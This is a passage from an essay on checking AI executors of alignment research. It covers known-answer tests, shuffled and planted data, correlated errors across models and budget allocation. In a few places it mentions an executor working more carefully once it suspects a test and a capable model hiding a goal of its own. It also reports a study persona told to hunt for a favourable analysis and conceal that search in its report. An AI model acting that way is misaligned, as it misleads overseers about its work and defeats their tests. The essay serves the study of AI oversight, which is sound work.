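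AI-run alignment research is carried out more like the study by Alizadeh and colleagues than the one by Huang and colleagues. Anthropic's automated researchers wrote code, looked at the results and tried again, as Claude Code and Codex did in the Alizadeh study. O'Donovan doubts that many people use AI as Huang and colleagues did, without checklists or code review. But someone who relies on a hundred alignment studies will usually read or average one main result from each, and the single estimates of Huang and colleagues are a better model for that use. Whoever commissions the studies should therefore record the main specification separately from the checks.

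Both studies started from existing data, so they don't cover the design choices in an alignment experiment. To compare those choices with human ones, a commissioner would have to hire researchers to design the same experiment without AI assistance, since the model's defaults could otherwise influence their designs.

A small group of researchers can find common options that the AI leaves out. If 58% of researchers choose an option, as with relative changes, there is a 93% chance that at least one of three independent researchers will choose it. If 16% choose it, the chance is about 83% with ten researchers. Measuring a shift in the median takes far more researchers. If estimates varied as much as the human estimates of market efficiency, the median of ten teams would have a standard error of about 2 points, more than twice the 0.9-point gap between the reported medians. Once the researchers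 have found a missing option, having the AI run the analysis both ways takes less work than recruiting more researchers.

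## Testing the AI where the right answer is known

If every model and every human researcher in a comparison makes the same poor choice, their results match and nobody has a reason to look further. A *known-answer test*, a study whose correct result the tester has fixed in advance, can still expose the error. Air-pollution research and brain imaging both relied for years on software defaults that distorted results, and researchers in both fields used such tests to measure the distortion.

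### A stopping rule in air-pollution research

From the early 1990s, many studies compared a city's daily deaths with the level of particles in its air. The effect of particles is small, and season and weather influence both deaths and pollution. Researchers therefore used generalized additive models, which fit flexible curves for season and temperature alongside the effect of pollution. They often ran these models in S-Plus, a statistics package.

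The models have no exact solution, so the program improves its estimates in rounds. It starts with every effect at zero, re-estimates each one while holding the others fixed, and stops when a round changes the fit by less than a set tolerance. In S-Plus 3.4 the default tolerance was 0.001, and the program stopped after ten rounds even if the fit was still changing. When pollution closely follows season and temperature, the estimates improve slowly, so the program can stop while it still attributes part of a seasonal effect to pollution.

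Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, tested the default settings on simulated death counts. They took real pollution and weather records from Pittsburgh, set the true effect at 0.51% more deaths for every 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, and generated 1,000 series of daily deaths. With the default settings, the estimates were 36% too high on average. A far stricter tolerance and up to 1,000 rounds of fitting reduced the error to 7%, and a simpler model with curves of a fixed form reduced it to 2%. The percentage error was larger when the true effect was smaller.

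Combining cities didn't prevent overestimates. A second simulation covered 90 American cities and set the true overall effect at 0.21%. All 100 combined estimates made with the default settings were above that value.

Dominici and colleagues write that the default settings were standard practice in environmental epidemiology until they began to investigate. Most studies of this type had used the affected statistical model, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003). The discovery came while the US Environmental Protection Agency was reviewing its limits on particles. *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* (Dominici, McDermott and Hastie, 2004) reports that the agency identified nearly 40 published articles important to the review and asked the investigators to reanalyse their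 data, which delayed the review.

Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002) say in *New Problems for an Old Design* that they first discovered the fault by exploring how sensitive their results were to the details of the model, not by testing it against a known answer. On the real data from 90 cities, the estimate fell from 0.41% with the default to 0.27% with strict settings and 0.21% with the simpler model. The settings mattered, but it took the simulations to show which estimate was likely to be closest to the truth, at least for data like those the researchers had generated.

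Every version still showed a link between particles and deaths, but the estimated effect was between a third and a half smaller. S-Plus 6.1 had a default tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and a default limit of 30 iterations. The same function also produced standard errors that were too small, which stricter settings did not fix, so Dominici, McDermott and Hastie wrote an extension that calculates them correctly.

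### Brain scans with nothing to find

Functional MRI records activity in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. To find clusters of active voxels, researchers often keep the voxels that pass a first threshold, such as p = 0.01, and then report any cluster larger than chance should produce. The software calculates this size cutoff from assumptions about how the noise in neighbouring voxels is related.

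Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested these methods in 2016 on scans of healthy people at rest. They analyzed the scans as if the people had performed a task, looking for activity linked to the task or for differences between randomly chosen groups. There was no task, so only 5% of analyses should have found anything at the 5% level. An early version of the work, *Can Parametric Statistical Methods Be Trusted for fMRI Based Group Studies?* (2015), describes 1,000 random analyses for each combination of settings and 1.92 million in total. Nichols writes in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) that the 2016 paper found false positive rates of 50% or more with a first threshold of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.001, the rate was much lower but still almost always above 5%.

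The methods assumed that the correlation between voxels fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, and the smoothness of the signal also varies across the brain. At the lower threshold, standard methods in all three leading packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI) gave too many false positives, so comparing the same analysis across them would not have exposed the fault. Earlier validation had mostly used simulated scans, which have simpler noise than real ones. Large, free collections of real scans made a better test possible.

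Most researchers seem to have accepted the threshold that their software offered. The blog includes counts from 480 published studies, which give the following picture for the three packages:

| Package | Default first threshold | Studies | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 298 | 0.001 (69%) |
| FSL | 0.01 | 68 | 0.01 (65%) |
| AFNI | None | 57 | 0.005 (42%) |

The original paper implied that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies, and newspapers repeated the number. Nichols regretted the implication, and the journal published a correction after first declining to. On the blog, Nichols estimates that about 15,000 papers used cluster methods with a correction for multiple testing, and that about 3,500 of these used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. Another 13,000 made no such correction, which is probably worse than using the faulty default. *Cluster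 failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later put the number of papers with the most problematic setting at about 2,500 of 23,000. Strong effects in those papers may well survive a reanalysis, but results that barely reached significance are much more doubtful.

Critics argued that the pretend tasks were unrealistic and that giving everyone the same task timing could have created real patterns. Eklund and colleagues responded by adding designs with two tasks and longer rests, one of which gave each person a different random order, but the false positive rates did not fall. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, pointed out that the results also depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans. The original study had left that setting at its default, which shows that a test of one default can leave another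 unexamined.

AFNI has since added a method that accounts for the slower fading. Users of all three packages can also run permutation tests, which compare the real result with results from many random rearrangements of the data and so need fewer assumptions about the noise.

### Building known-answer tests for an AI executor

The simplest test is to have an executor compare a model with itself. The tester supplies one model under two names, says that one version has had honesty training, and asks whether deception fell. Any difference the executor reports is false. If the executor also writes the questions and collects the answers, the test covers its design choices as well as its analysis. Li and Ni used a version of this test on their own statistical method, comparing language models with themselves on two halves of a set of prompt variants. Their method, which counts a model as the winner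 only if it wins both with and without solved examples in the prompt, produced a false winner in 3.6% of cases, compared with 18.7% for a pooled comparison.

Comparing a model with itself can't reveal every default. Two copies of the same model refuse equally often, so an executor that counts refusals and one that leaves them out would both correctly find no difference.

A tester can build a null test from the study's real data by randomly reassigning the labels "before training" and "after training" among the answers. The answers keep their refusals, odd formatting and incoherent passages, but the labels become meaningless. If the study asked each question ten times at each stage, the tester should give all ten answers in a set the same label. Relabeling answers individually would break up these sets, and the test could then miss an executor that wrongly ignores the grouping.

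To check whether an executor gets the size of an effect right, the tester has to plant an effect of known size. In the invented deception study, the tester could take the 100 answers from before training, replace 36 of the 90 statements, chosen at random, with refusals, and label the result "after training". On average, this reproduces the study's after-training figures without changing the rate of honesty among the remaining statements. An executor that divides by all responses will report a fall of 16 points, so the tester must settle which rate the commissioner wants before deciding which answer counts as correct.

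Repeated planted studies also measure the shared offset. In the earlier example of 25 studies, nine planted studies would be enough to measure it with a standard error of 1 point.

A more demanding test uses a model trained to have a hidden behaviour. A developer could train one copy of a model to lie about chemistry, leave a second copy unchanged, and ask the executor to measure deception in both. This tests whether the executor looks in the right places. An executor that always asks general-knowledge questions might miss the lying. The answer key is less certain than with altered answers, because training may not fully work or the lying may spread to other subjects. The developer therefore has to measure the behaviour thoroughly before using the model as a test.

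### Shuffled data and planted signals in practice

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* applied shuffling and planted signals to an AI analyst, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. The analyst answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 published datasets, on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, 100 runs used the real data and 100 used data with every column shuffled independently, which destroys any relationship between columns.

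In both sets of runs, the researchers also made changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones, swapped the column names, opened the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes, or opened it with a strong belief that the answer was no. Each of these five changes accounted for 20 of the 100 runs.

The results then went through two checks. The "Yes" check asks whether the average answer on real data is reliably above 50. The overlap check compares the distributions of answers on real and shuffled data, where 0 means that they are completely separate and 1 that they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2. Six of the 11 datasets show the range of results:

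| Question | Average, shuffled data | Average, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect teaching ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do soccer players with darker skin get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | "Yes" only |
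| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, five passed neither, and the one on schools passed only the first. The agent's average on shuffled data was below 33 for every dataset, so it had no general habit of answering yes. But some individual runs reported strong relationships in shuffled data. In some of these runs the agent had misunderstood statistical significance. In others it had tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value, a default that a reviewer could look for in the logs. On the real data, every dataset had at least one run that answered yes, including the five that passed neither check.

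The researchers then planted signals of known strength by building an artificial outcome from a linear regression and adding noise. As the share of variation explained by the signal rose from 0% to 1% to 10%, the agent's answers generally moved further towards yes. On two datasets they moved towards no, which was correct because the questions asked about an effect in the opposite direction to the signal. In another test, the researchers used data with a 1% signal as the null, to represent an effect too small to matter. The agent's average answer for red cards and mortgages was yes even on that null, so those two datasets no longer passed. An agent that treats any statistically significant effect as a yes will answer yes to an effect this small whenever the dataset is large enough.

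Asking an agent how stable its conclusion is doesn't replace these runs. A second copy of the agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated at 0.34 with the actual proportion on real data and at only 0.18 on shuffled data.

The two checks show whether a yes answer depends on the data, but not whether an estimate is the right size. An agent that consistently overstated real effects by 36%, as S-Plus did in the Pittsburgh simulation, could pass both. For a study that has to report how far deception fell, planting effects of known size is a more useful test.

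### Nine false alarms in forty comparisons

In another invented example, an executor compares a model with itself 40 times. Each comparison uses two new random samples of questions, one for each side, and the model answers each question ten times. The executor declares 9 of the 40 differences significant at the 5% level.

A sound method would produce 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms on average. If the comparisons are independent, the number of false alarms follows a binomial distribution, so

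P(9 or more) = the sum, for *k* from 9 to 40, of C(40, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(40 − *k*) ≈ 0.00013

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* comparisons from 40. Chance alone would give such a result about once in 7,700 batches. Even five false alarms would be a reason to investigate, because a sound method gives five or more in only about 5% of batches.

A low count is much weaker evidence that the method is sound. If the true false alarm rate were 10%, twice what it should be, the executor would still have a 63% chance of producing four or fewer false alarms in 40 comparisons. The commissioner would need several hundred comparisons to detect a fault of that size reliably.

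At least two defaults would produce a false alarm rate close to the observed 22.5%, so the count of nine doesn't identify the cause. An executor that ran five independent tests and reported the most favourable would raise a false alarm 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time. An executor whose standard errors were too small by a factor of 1.6 would have about the same rate. Its standard errors would be that small if it treated the ten answers to each question as independent when they had a correlation of 0.18. The true variance would then be 1 + 9 × 0.18 = 2.6 times what the executor assumed, and √2.6 ≈ 1.6.

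To trace the cause, the commissioner first lists the forks in the executor's code and checks whether its choices varied. If it grouped answers by question in some comparisons and not in others, the false alarms may all come from the ungrouped ones. An executor with a firm default will have made the same choice all 40 times, so the commissioner has to change the code. The saved answers from the 40 comparisons go through the analysis again with one fork switched at a time:

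| Change to the analysis | Significant differences out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Leave out refusals | 9 |
| Drop incoherent answers | 8 |
| Report only the first test in the log | 8 |
| Group answers by question | 2 |

These results suggest that the grouping is causing the false alarms. But when the commissioner tries many forks, one change might reduce the number of false alarms by luck, so the commissioner should confirm the finding on 40 new comparisons. If no single change works, two faulty choices may each be enough to cause false alarms, and the commissioner has to change both at once. A reanalysis won't reveal faults in how the executor collects the answers, such as using different instructions for the two sides. To find those, the commissioner has to rerun the experiment.

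Using a stricter significance level would not solve the problem. With standard errors too small by a factor of 1.6, the executor would still raise a false alarm about 11% of the time at the 1% level. Eklund and colleagues found the same problem in a standard FSL method, where moving from the 5% to the 1% level removed only about 31% of false positives instead of the expected 80%.

### How a known answer can mislead

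An executor may recognise the data. The datasets in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* are all in the published literature, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have seen them in training. An agent that remembers the red-card study could give a sensible answer without a sound analysis. The type of change the researchers made, including removing column names, explained less than 6% of the variation in answers for any dataset, so the agent probably wasn't relying heavily on the names. But the question still identified the study. New, unpublished data avoid this problem and are easy to produce for alignment experiments, since a model can answer new questions at any time.

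The executor may also notice that it is being tested. Shuffling every column makes a dataset look strange. In data on tooth loss, for example, even age would no longer be related to the number of missing teeth. An executor that suspects a test might check its work more carefully than usual, and the test would measure how well it can work rather than what it does by default. Shuffling only the labels that matter keeps the rest of the data realistic. The tester can also mix test cases with ordinary assignments in the same format and compare the logs to see whether the executor worked more carefully on the tests.

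Sometimes the answer assumed to be right is wrong. In brain scans from Oulu, one of three sites in the imaging study, even permutation tests gave too many false positives when used to look for activity within a single group. Eklund and colleagues traced the problem largely to signals near a large vein, which happened to match the timing of the pretended tasks in many people. The scans therefore contained a real pattern, but thought hadn't produced it. After the researchers trained a cleaning program on the Oulu data and used a two-sided test, the false positive rate fell to the expected level.

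A test can also be too easy. FLAME1, an option in FSL, rarely gave false positives on the resting scans. It estimates how much a task's effect varies from person to person, and with no task there was no such variation. When the researchers compared groups in which a real task had equal effects, FLAME1 gave false positives as often as FSL's simpler method. Planted signals have a similar weakness. The artificial outcomes in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* came from a linear regression, so an agent that always uses linear regression would always use the right method. Real deception is unlikely to match an agent's usual method so well, and testers mostly plant the kinds of effect they have already thought of.

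A developer can train a small model to lie about chemistry and know roughly what an audit should find, but nobody knows the answer to the most important question about a highly capable model, which is whether it hides a goal of its own. Passing tests on small models is reassuring only if the executor would make the same choices, and the same errors, when it studies the larger one. Failing is more informative, because an executor that finds differences between identical small models will probably find them between identical large ones.

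Testers can close part of the gap by making known changes to the capable model's own answers. If a tester replaces a random 40% of the model's statements with refusals, the share of lies among the remaining statements should stay about the same. The tester can therefore check whether the executor handles refusals correctly without knowing the model's true rate of deception.

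## Choosing executors whose errors differ

A known-answer test measures an executor's offset only on the kinds of study that someone thought to plant. To limit the offset elsewhere, a commissioner can spread the work over executors that err in different directions, so that their errors partly cancel. The second executor might be another run of the same model, the same model with different tools, another version, a model from another vendor, or a team of people. These options differ greatly in cost, and any of them may still make the same mistakes as the first executor, a problem that engineers of safety-critical software ran into forty years ago.

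### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*N-version programming* is a way of making software more reliable. Several programmers write the same program without consulting each other, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method works best if the versions fail independently, because two of them will then rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students (9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine) each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students shared only the written specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs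 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so using two universities gave no protection. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which gives wrong results in close cases because computers round numbers. Others handled only one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One explanation Knight and Leveson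 offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students disputed the result. They called the experiment a small class project with too little testing, argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and said that their own experiments had come out differently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that none of the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. The most recent UCLA experiment had used a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.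 A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had meanwhile tested 20 programs and also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case because their critics never showed that a better process would remove the shared failures. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

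Redundancy still helped. With three of the 27 programs voting, the failure rate fell from about 700 per million to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 1.

### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex, running 23 models in total. Each model wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those had no failures on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

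Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The smallest circle can be much smaller than the other when the points lie almost in a line.

Changing the coding tool and the model together reduced the overlap only slightly. Where both programs in a pair sometimes failed, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools. The share was also 55% for pairs written in different programming languages.

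Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one program with 10,469 failures accounts for most of that improvement. Without it, the average for a single program would have been 173. Voting is much better at removing errors that only one executor makes than errors that many executors share. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs because two of their three members failed on the same inputs.

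Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, separated the sources of variety more cleanly. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They calculated what share of the improvement expected if failures were independent was achieved by voting among five programs. The share was 24% when one model wrote all five programs and 44% when different models wrote them. Varying the language raised the share from 37% to 44%, while varying the prompt raised it only from 42% to 44%.

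### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of different vendors' models. It used multiple-choice tests to study more than 350 models, most from two public leaderboards. When two models on the HELM leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%.

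Some of this agreement would occur by chance. A question with *k* options has *k* − 1 wrong ones, so two models that each pick a wrong option at random will agree with probability 1/(*k* − 1). HELM's questions have four options, so the chance rate is 1/3. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten, and the chance rate averages 12.7% over all of them. Models therefore agreed 27 to 30 percentage points more often than they would by chance.

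Sharing a developer explained little of this excess. It added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, after Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as shared architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Models from different companies can also be very similar. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection.

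Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If two independent models each pick among three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for each question's difficulty and how tempting each wrong option is. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

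But this baseline can also hide real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, a mistake that all the models made looked like the result of a hard question, so the models seemed unrelated. The similarity reappeared when other models were added. Jo and colleagues conclude that the right explanation can't be determined from the data.

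If every executor gets a question wrong, their average is wrong too, whether the cause is the question's difficulty or the models' training. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because people may find the same question hard but are less likely to share a mistake that comes from the models' training.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Their measure corrects for accuracy:

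similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between models has to be corrected for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models were more alike. They also found that judge models give higher scores to models that resemble them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. A commissioner who hires executors from several vendors should therefore vary the judge as well, or the same judge's preferences will affect every study.

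The trend with capability does not always hold. In the programming study, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had *less* in common with other models, perhaps because they no longer made the simple errors that weak models share.

### Measurements on recent models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked recent models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Across all six commercial models, the average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.42 if they came from different vendors and 0.40 if both were Gemini models. The correlations barely changed after controlling for how hard smaller models found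 each item, so difficulty of that kind doesn't explain them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasting, though a less reliable one. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. But each error is the prediction minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who both said roughly 50% every time would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. For this reason, the result probably overstates how similar the models' judgement is.

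Other results are less discouraging. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four prompts and found real similarity between models, but few people were rejected by every model, and rewording the prompt produced some variety even within one model. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks had a correlation of 0.12, while the average correlation within a group of weaker models was 0.90.

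The particular pair of models can therefore matter more than the number of vendors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a judge from Google's Gemma family and the larger of two Qwen judges were more alike than those of the two Qwen judges. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models both the accuracy of each candidate and the correlation between candidates' errors when choosing a panel.

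### From test answers to analytic choices

A test question has a right answer, so models that make the same mistake on it share a gap in knowledge or were misled by the same wrong option. An analytic choice can have several defensible options, and two models with the same knowledge can prefer different ones, as Claude and Codex agents did when they measured trading volume. Models with different gaps in their knowledge can also share a default.

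The correlation between two models' errors describes how those errors vary together from question to question, after subtracting each model's average error. It therefore leaves out the offset in a study that measures a rate or an average score, because that offset is an average error. Suppose two judges rate how deceptive three answers are. One judge's ratings are too high by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the other's are too low by 3, 2 and 1 points. Their errors are perfectly correlated because both rise by 1 point from each answer to the next, yet the first judge overstates deception by 2 points on average and the second understates it by 2. Two judges with uncorrelated errors could both overstate it by 2 points on average.

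Open-ended tasks are closer to research, and models give similar answers on them too. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes two such studies. One found that different models give similar answers to real-world queries. The other found that 27 models made a narrower range of claims than a basic web search returns. The models did not design or analyse experiments in either study.

Giving several families the same planted studies would provide the best measurement. If four families overstate a known effect by 5, 4, 6 and 1 points, they share an average offset of 4 points, and each family's difference from that average is specific to it.

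### Which new executor helps most

Repeating the same model helps least. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of separate runs of one model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten runs were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The evidence supports roughly the following order, from least to most useful:

| New executor | Main evidence | Likely effect on shared error |
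|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same model | Correlation of 0.68 between runs in forecasting | Reduces run error only |
| Same model, new prompt or tools | Varied prompts barely improved voting in Nogueira and colleagues | Small |
| Another version from the same vendor | Correlation of 0.40 between Gemini judges in Hossain and colleagues | Unpredictable |
| Another vendor's model | Correlation of 0.42 between vendors in the same test, but 44% of the possible gain in code against 24% for one model | Moderate, and dependent on the pair |
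| Human team | Correlations of about 0.1 between annotators, and some analytic options that no AI run chose | Probably the largest |

The order of the middle rows is uncertain. Ron and colleagues changed the model whenever they changed the coding tool, so no comparison isolates the tool's effect. A new version can also change a default sharply, as happened between Sonnet and Opus in the trading data. Switching vendors is still safer than switching versions, mainly because two versions from one vendor are more likely to share training data and methods.

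Human teams are the better choice only if they work without AI, since they might otherwise adopt a model's defaults. Spiro compared forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, from before and after the launch of ChatGPT and detected no such influence. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled.

### Dividing a budget

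The earlier example gave one executor an offset with variance 16 and run errors with variance 9. Suppose that 6 of the 16 belongs to an error that all AI families share and 10 is peculiar to each family. These figures are invented. The result of one study then has four parts:

estimate = true effect + error shared by all AI families + error of this family + run error

With *F* families and *n* runs in total, divided equally,

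variance of the average = 6 + 10/*F* + 9/*n*

More runs reduce only the last term. More families reduce the middle term, and nothing done with AI executors alone reduces the first.

| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 runs in one family | 6 + 10 + 0.36 = 16.36 | 4.04 |
| 5 runs, one in each of five families | 6 + 2 + 1.8 = 9.8 | 3.13 |
| 25 runs, five in each of five families | 6 + 2 + 0.36 = 8.36 | 2.89 |
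| Unlimited families and runs | 6 | 2.45 |
| Five independent human teams, variance 25 each | 25/5 = 5 | 2.24 |
| The 25-run, five-family panel and the five human teams | 1/(1/8.36 + 1/5) = 3.13 | 1.77 |

Five runs spread over five families beat 25 runs in one family. The last row weights each panel by the inverse of its variance, which gives the human teams 63% of the weight and the AI panel 37%.

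In the same example, quadrupling the five-family panel's runs to 100 would lower the standard error from 2.89 to 2.84. Adding one human team instead would lower it to 2.50, nearly as low as with unlimited AI families. A human study costs far more than an agent's, but it is the better use of additional money because no number of further runs in the same five families would bring the error below 2.83.

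How many runs to buy in each family depends on the cost of adding a family, which includes adapting the tools and running known-answer tests. The combination that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is

runs per family = √((run variance / family variance) × (cost of adding a family / cost of one run))

If adding a family takes as many resources as 20 runs, the best number of runs per family is √(0.9 × 20), or about 4. If it takes almost no extra resources, one run in each of many families is best. Different families should therefore get first priority, followed by human teams, with repeat runs added only while run error is still a large part of the total.

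The rule assumes that all executors measure the same quantity. If one family reports the deception rate among all responses and another reports it among answered questions, the average of the two measures neither rate. The rule also assumes that the AI executors are equally accurate. If the study compares two training methods, each family should test both, so that any constant offset in its measurements still cancels.

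The invented variances may overstate the benefit of the mixed panel. They imply a correlation of 6/25, or 0.24, between studies from different families. If the real value were 0.42, as between the vendors' judges in Hossain and colleagues' test, the five-family panel would have a standard error of 3.46. At 0.56, the standard error would be 3.84, only slightly lower than for 25 runs in one family. Those correlations come from single verdicts, but they are a reason to measure the gain before counting on it.

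The human teams may not be independent of the models either. For questions resolved before ChatGPT existed, Spiro found that the topics where human forecasters made their largest errors closely matched those where the models did. The match rests on only five topics, but it is plausible because models learn from what people write. Suppose the variances above include an error with variance 3 that every person and every model shares. The five human teams would then have a standard error of 2.72 instead of 2.24, and the combined panel 2.33 instead of 1.77. Combining people and models would still be worthwhile, but the advantage would be much smaller.

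### Weak executors and confidential models

A new executor brings its own errors, and a weak one may make the combined result less accurate. In a plain average of two families, adding the second helps only if the variance of its own errors is less than three times that of the first. Weighting can reduce the error a weak family adds, but someone must first measure each family's accuracy.

Real panels sometimes do worse than their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer, so the right answer could be outvoted. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, every Codex program that passed the entry tests ran without a failure, so anyone who happened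 to choose Codex alone would have beaten the average trio. Nogueira and colleagues' one-model panels were also more reliable than their mixed ones (94% against 91%), even though voting improved them less. Strong models probably supplied more of the one-model panels, since each panel needed several working programs from the same model.

A commissioner can still use a weaker executor without averaging in its results. If it disagrees with the main executor, someone compares their code to find the analytic choice on which they differed, then decides which option answers the question. This uses the weaker executor's different habits without giving its mistakes any weight.

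Confidentiality is harder to work around. A laboratory may be unable to send an unreleased model's answers, let alone the model, to a competitor's system. Following Huang and colleagues' approach to their confidential trading data, the laboratory could have a rival's model write the test questions, the judge's instructions and the analysis code, then run everything on its own machines. But the rival's model would never see the results, so it couldn't detect a broken test.

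Outside researchers can work inside the laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory can also download open-weight models, whose files are public, and run them internally. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of small open-weight judges correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading commercial models. But these judges were right just 66% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%, so some of that independence is probably noise. Adding five of them to the six commercial judges doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% on their own.

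## Varying the analysis while keeping one model

Instead of adding executors, a commissioner can keep one and make it carry out analyses it would not choose by default. The commissioner can do this indirectly, by giving each run a different persona (a description of who the analyst is and what it believes), or directly, by having the model list the options at each fork and run the defensible combinations.

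### Personas that push the analysis

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu gave five personas to each of four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. The agents analysed three datasets: red cards in soccer, how long programmers take with and without AI help, and television news and political views. For each dataset, every agent had to estimate the same quantity, so disagreements couldn't come from measuring different things. One persona suspected that the hypothesis was false, one was neutral, and one expected it to be true. The other two were told to search for the most favourable analysis they could defend, and the more extreme of them was also told not to mention this in the report.

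An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the most sceptical one for television news, and 66 points higher for programming. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Most of the gap came from the instructions to search, since the personas that only expected the hypothesis to be true or false differed modestly.

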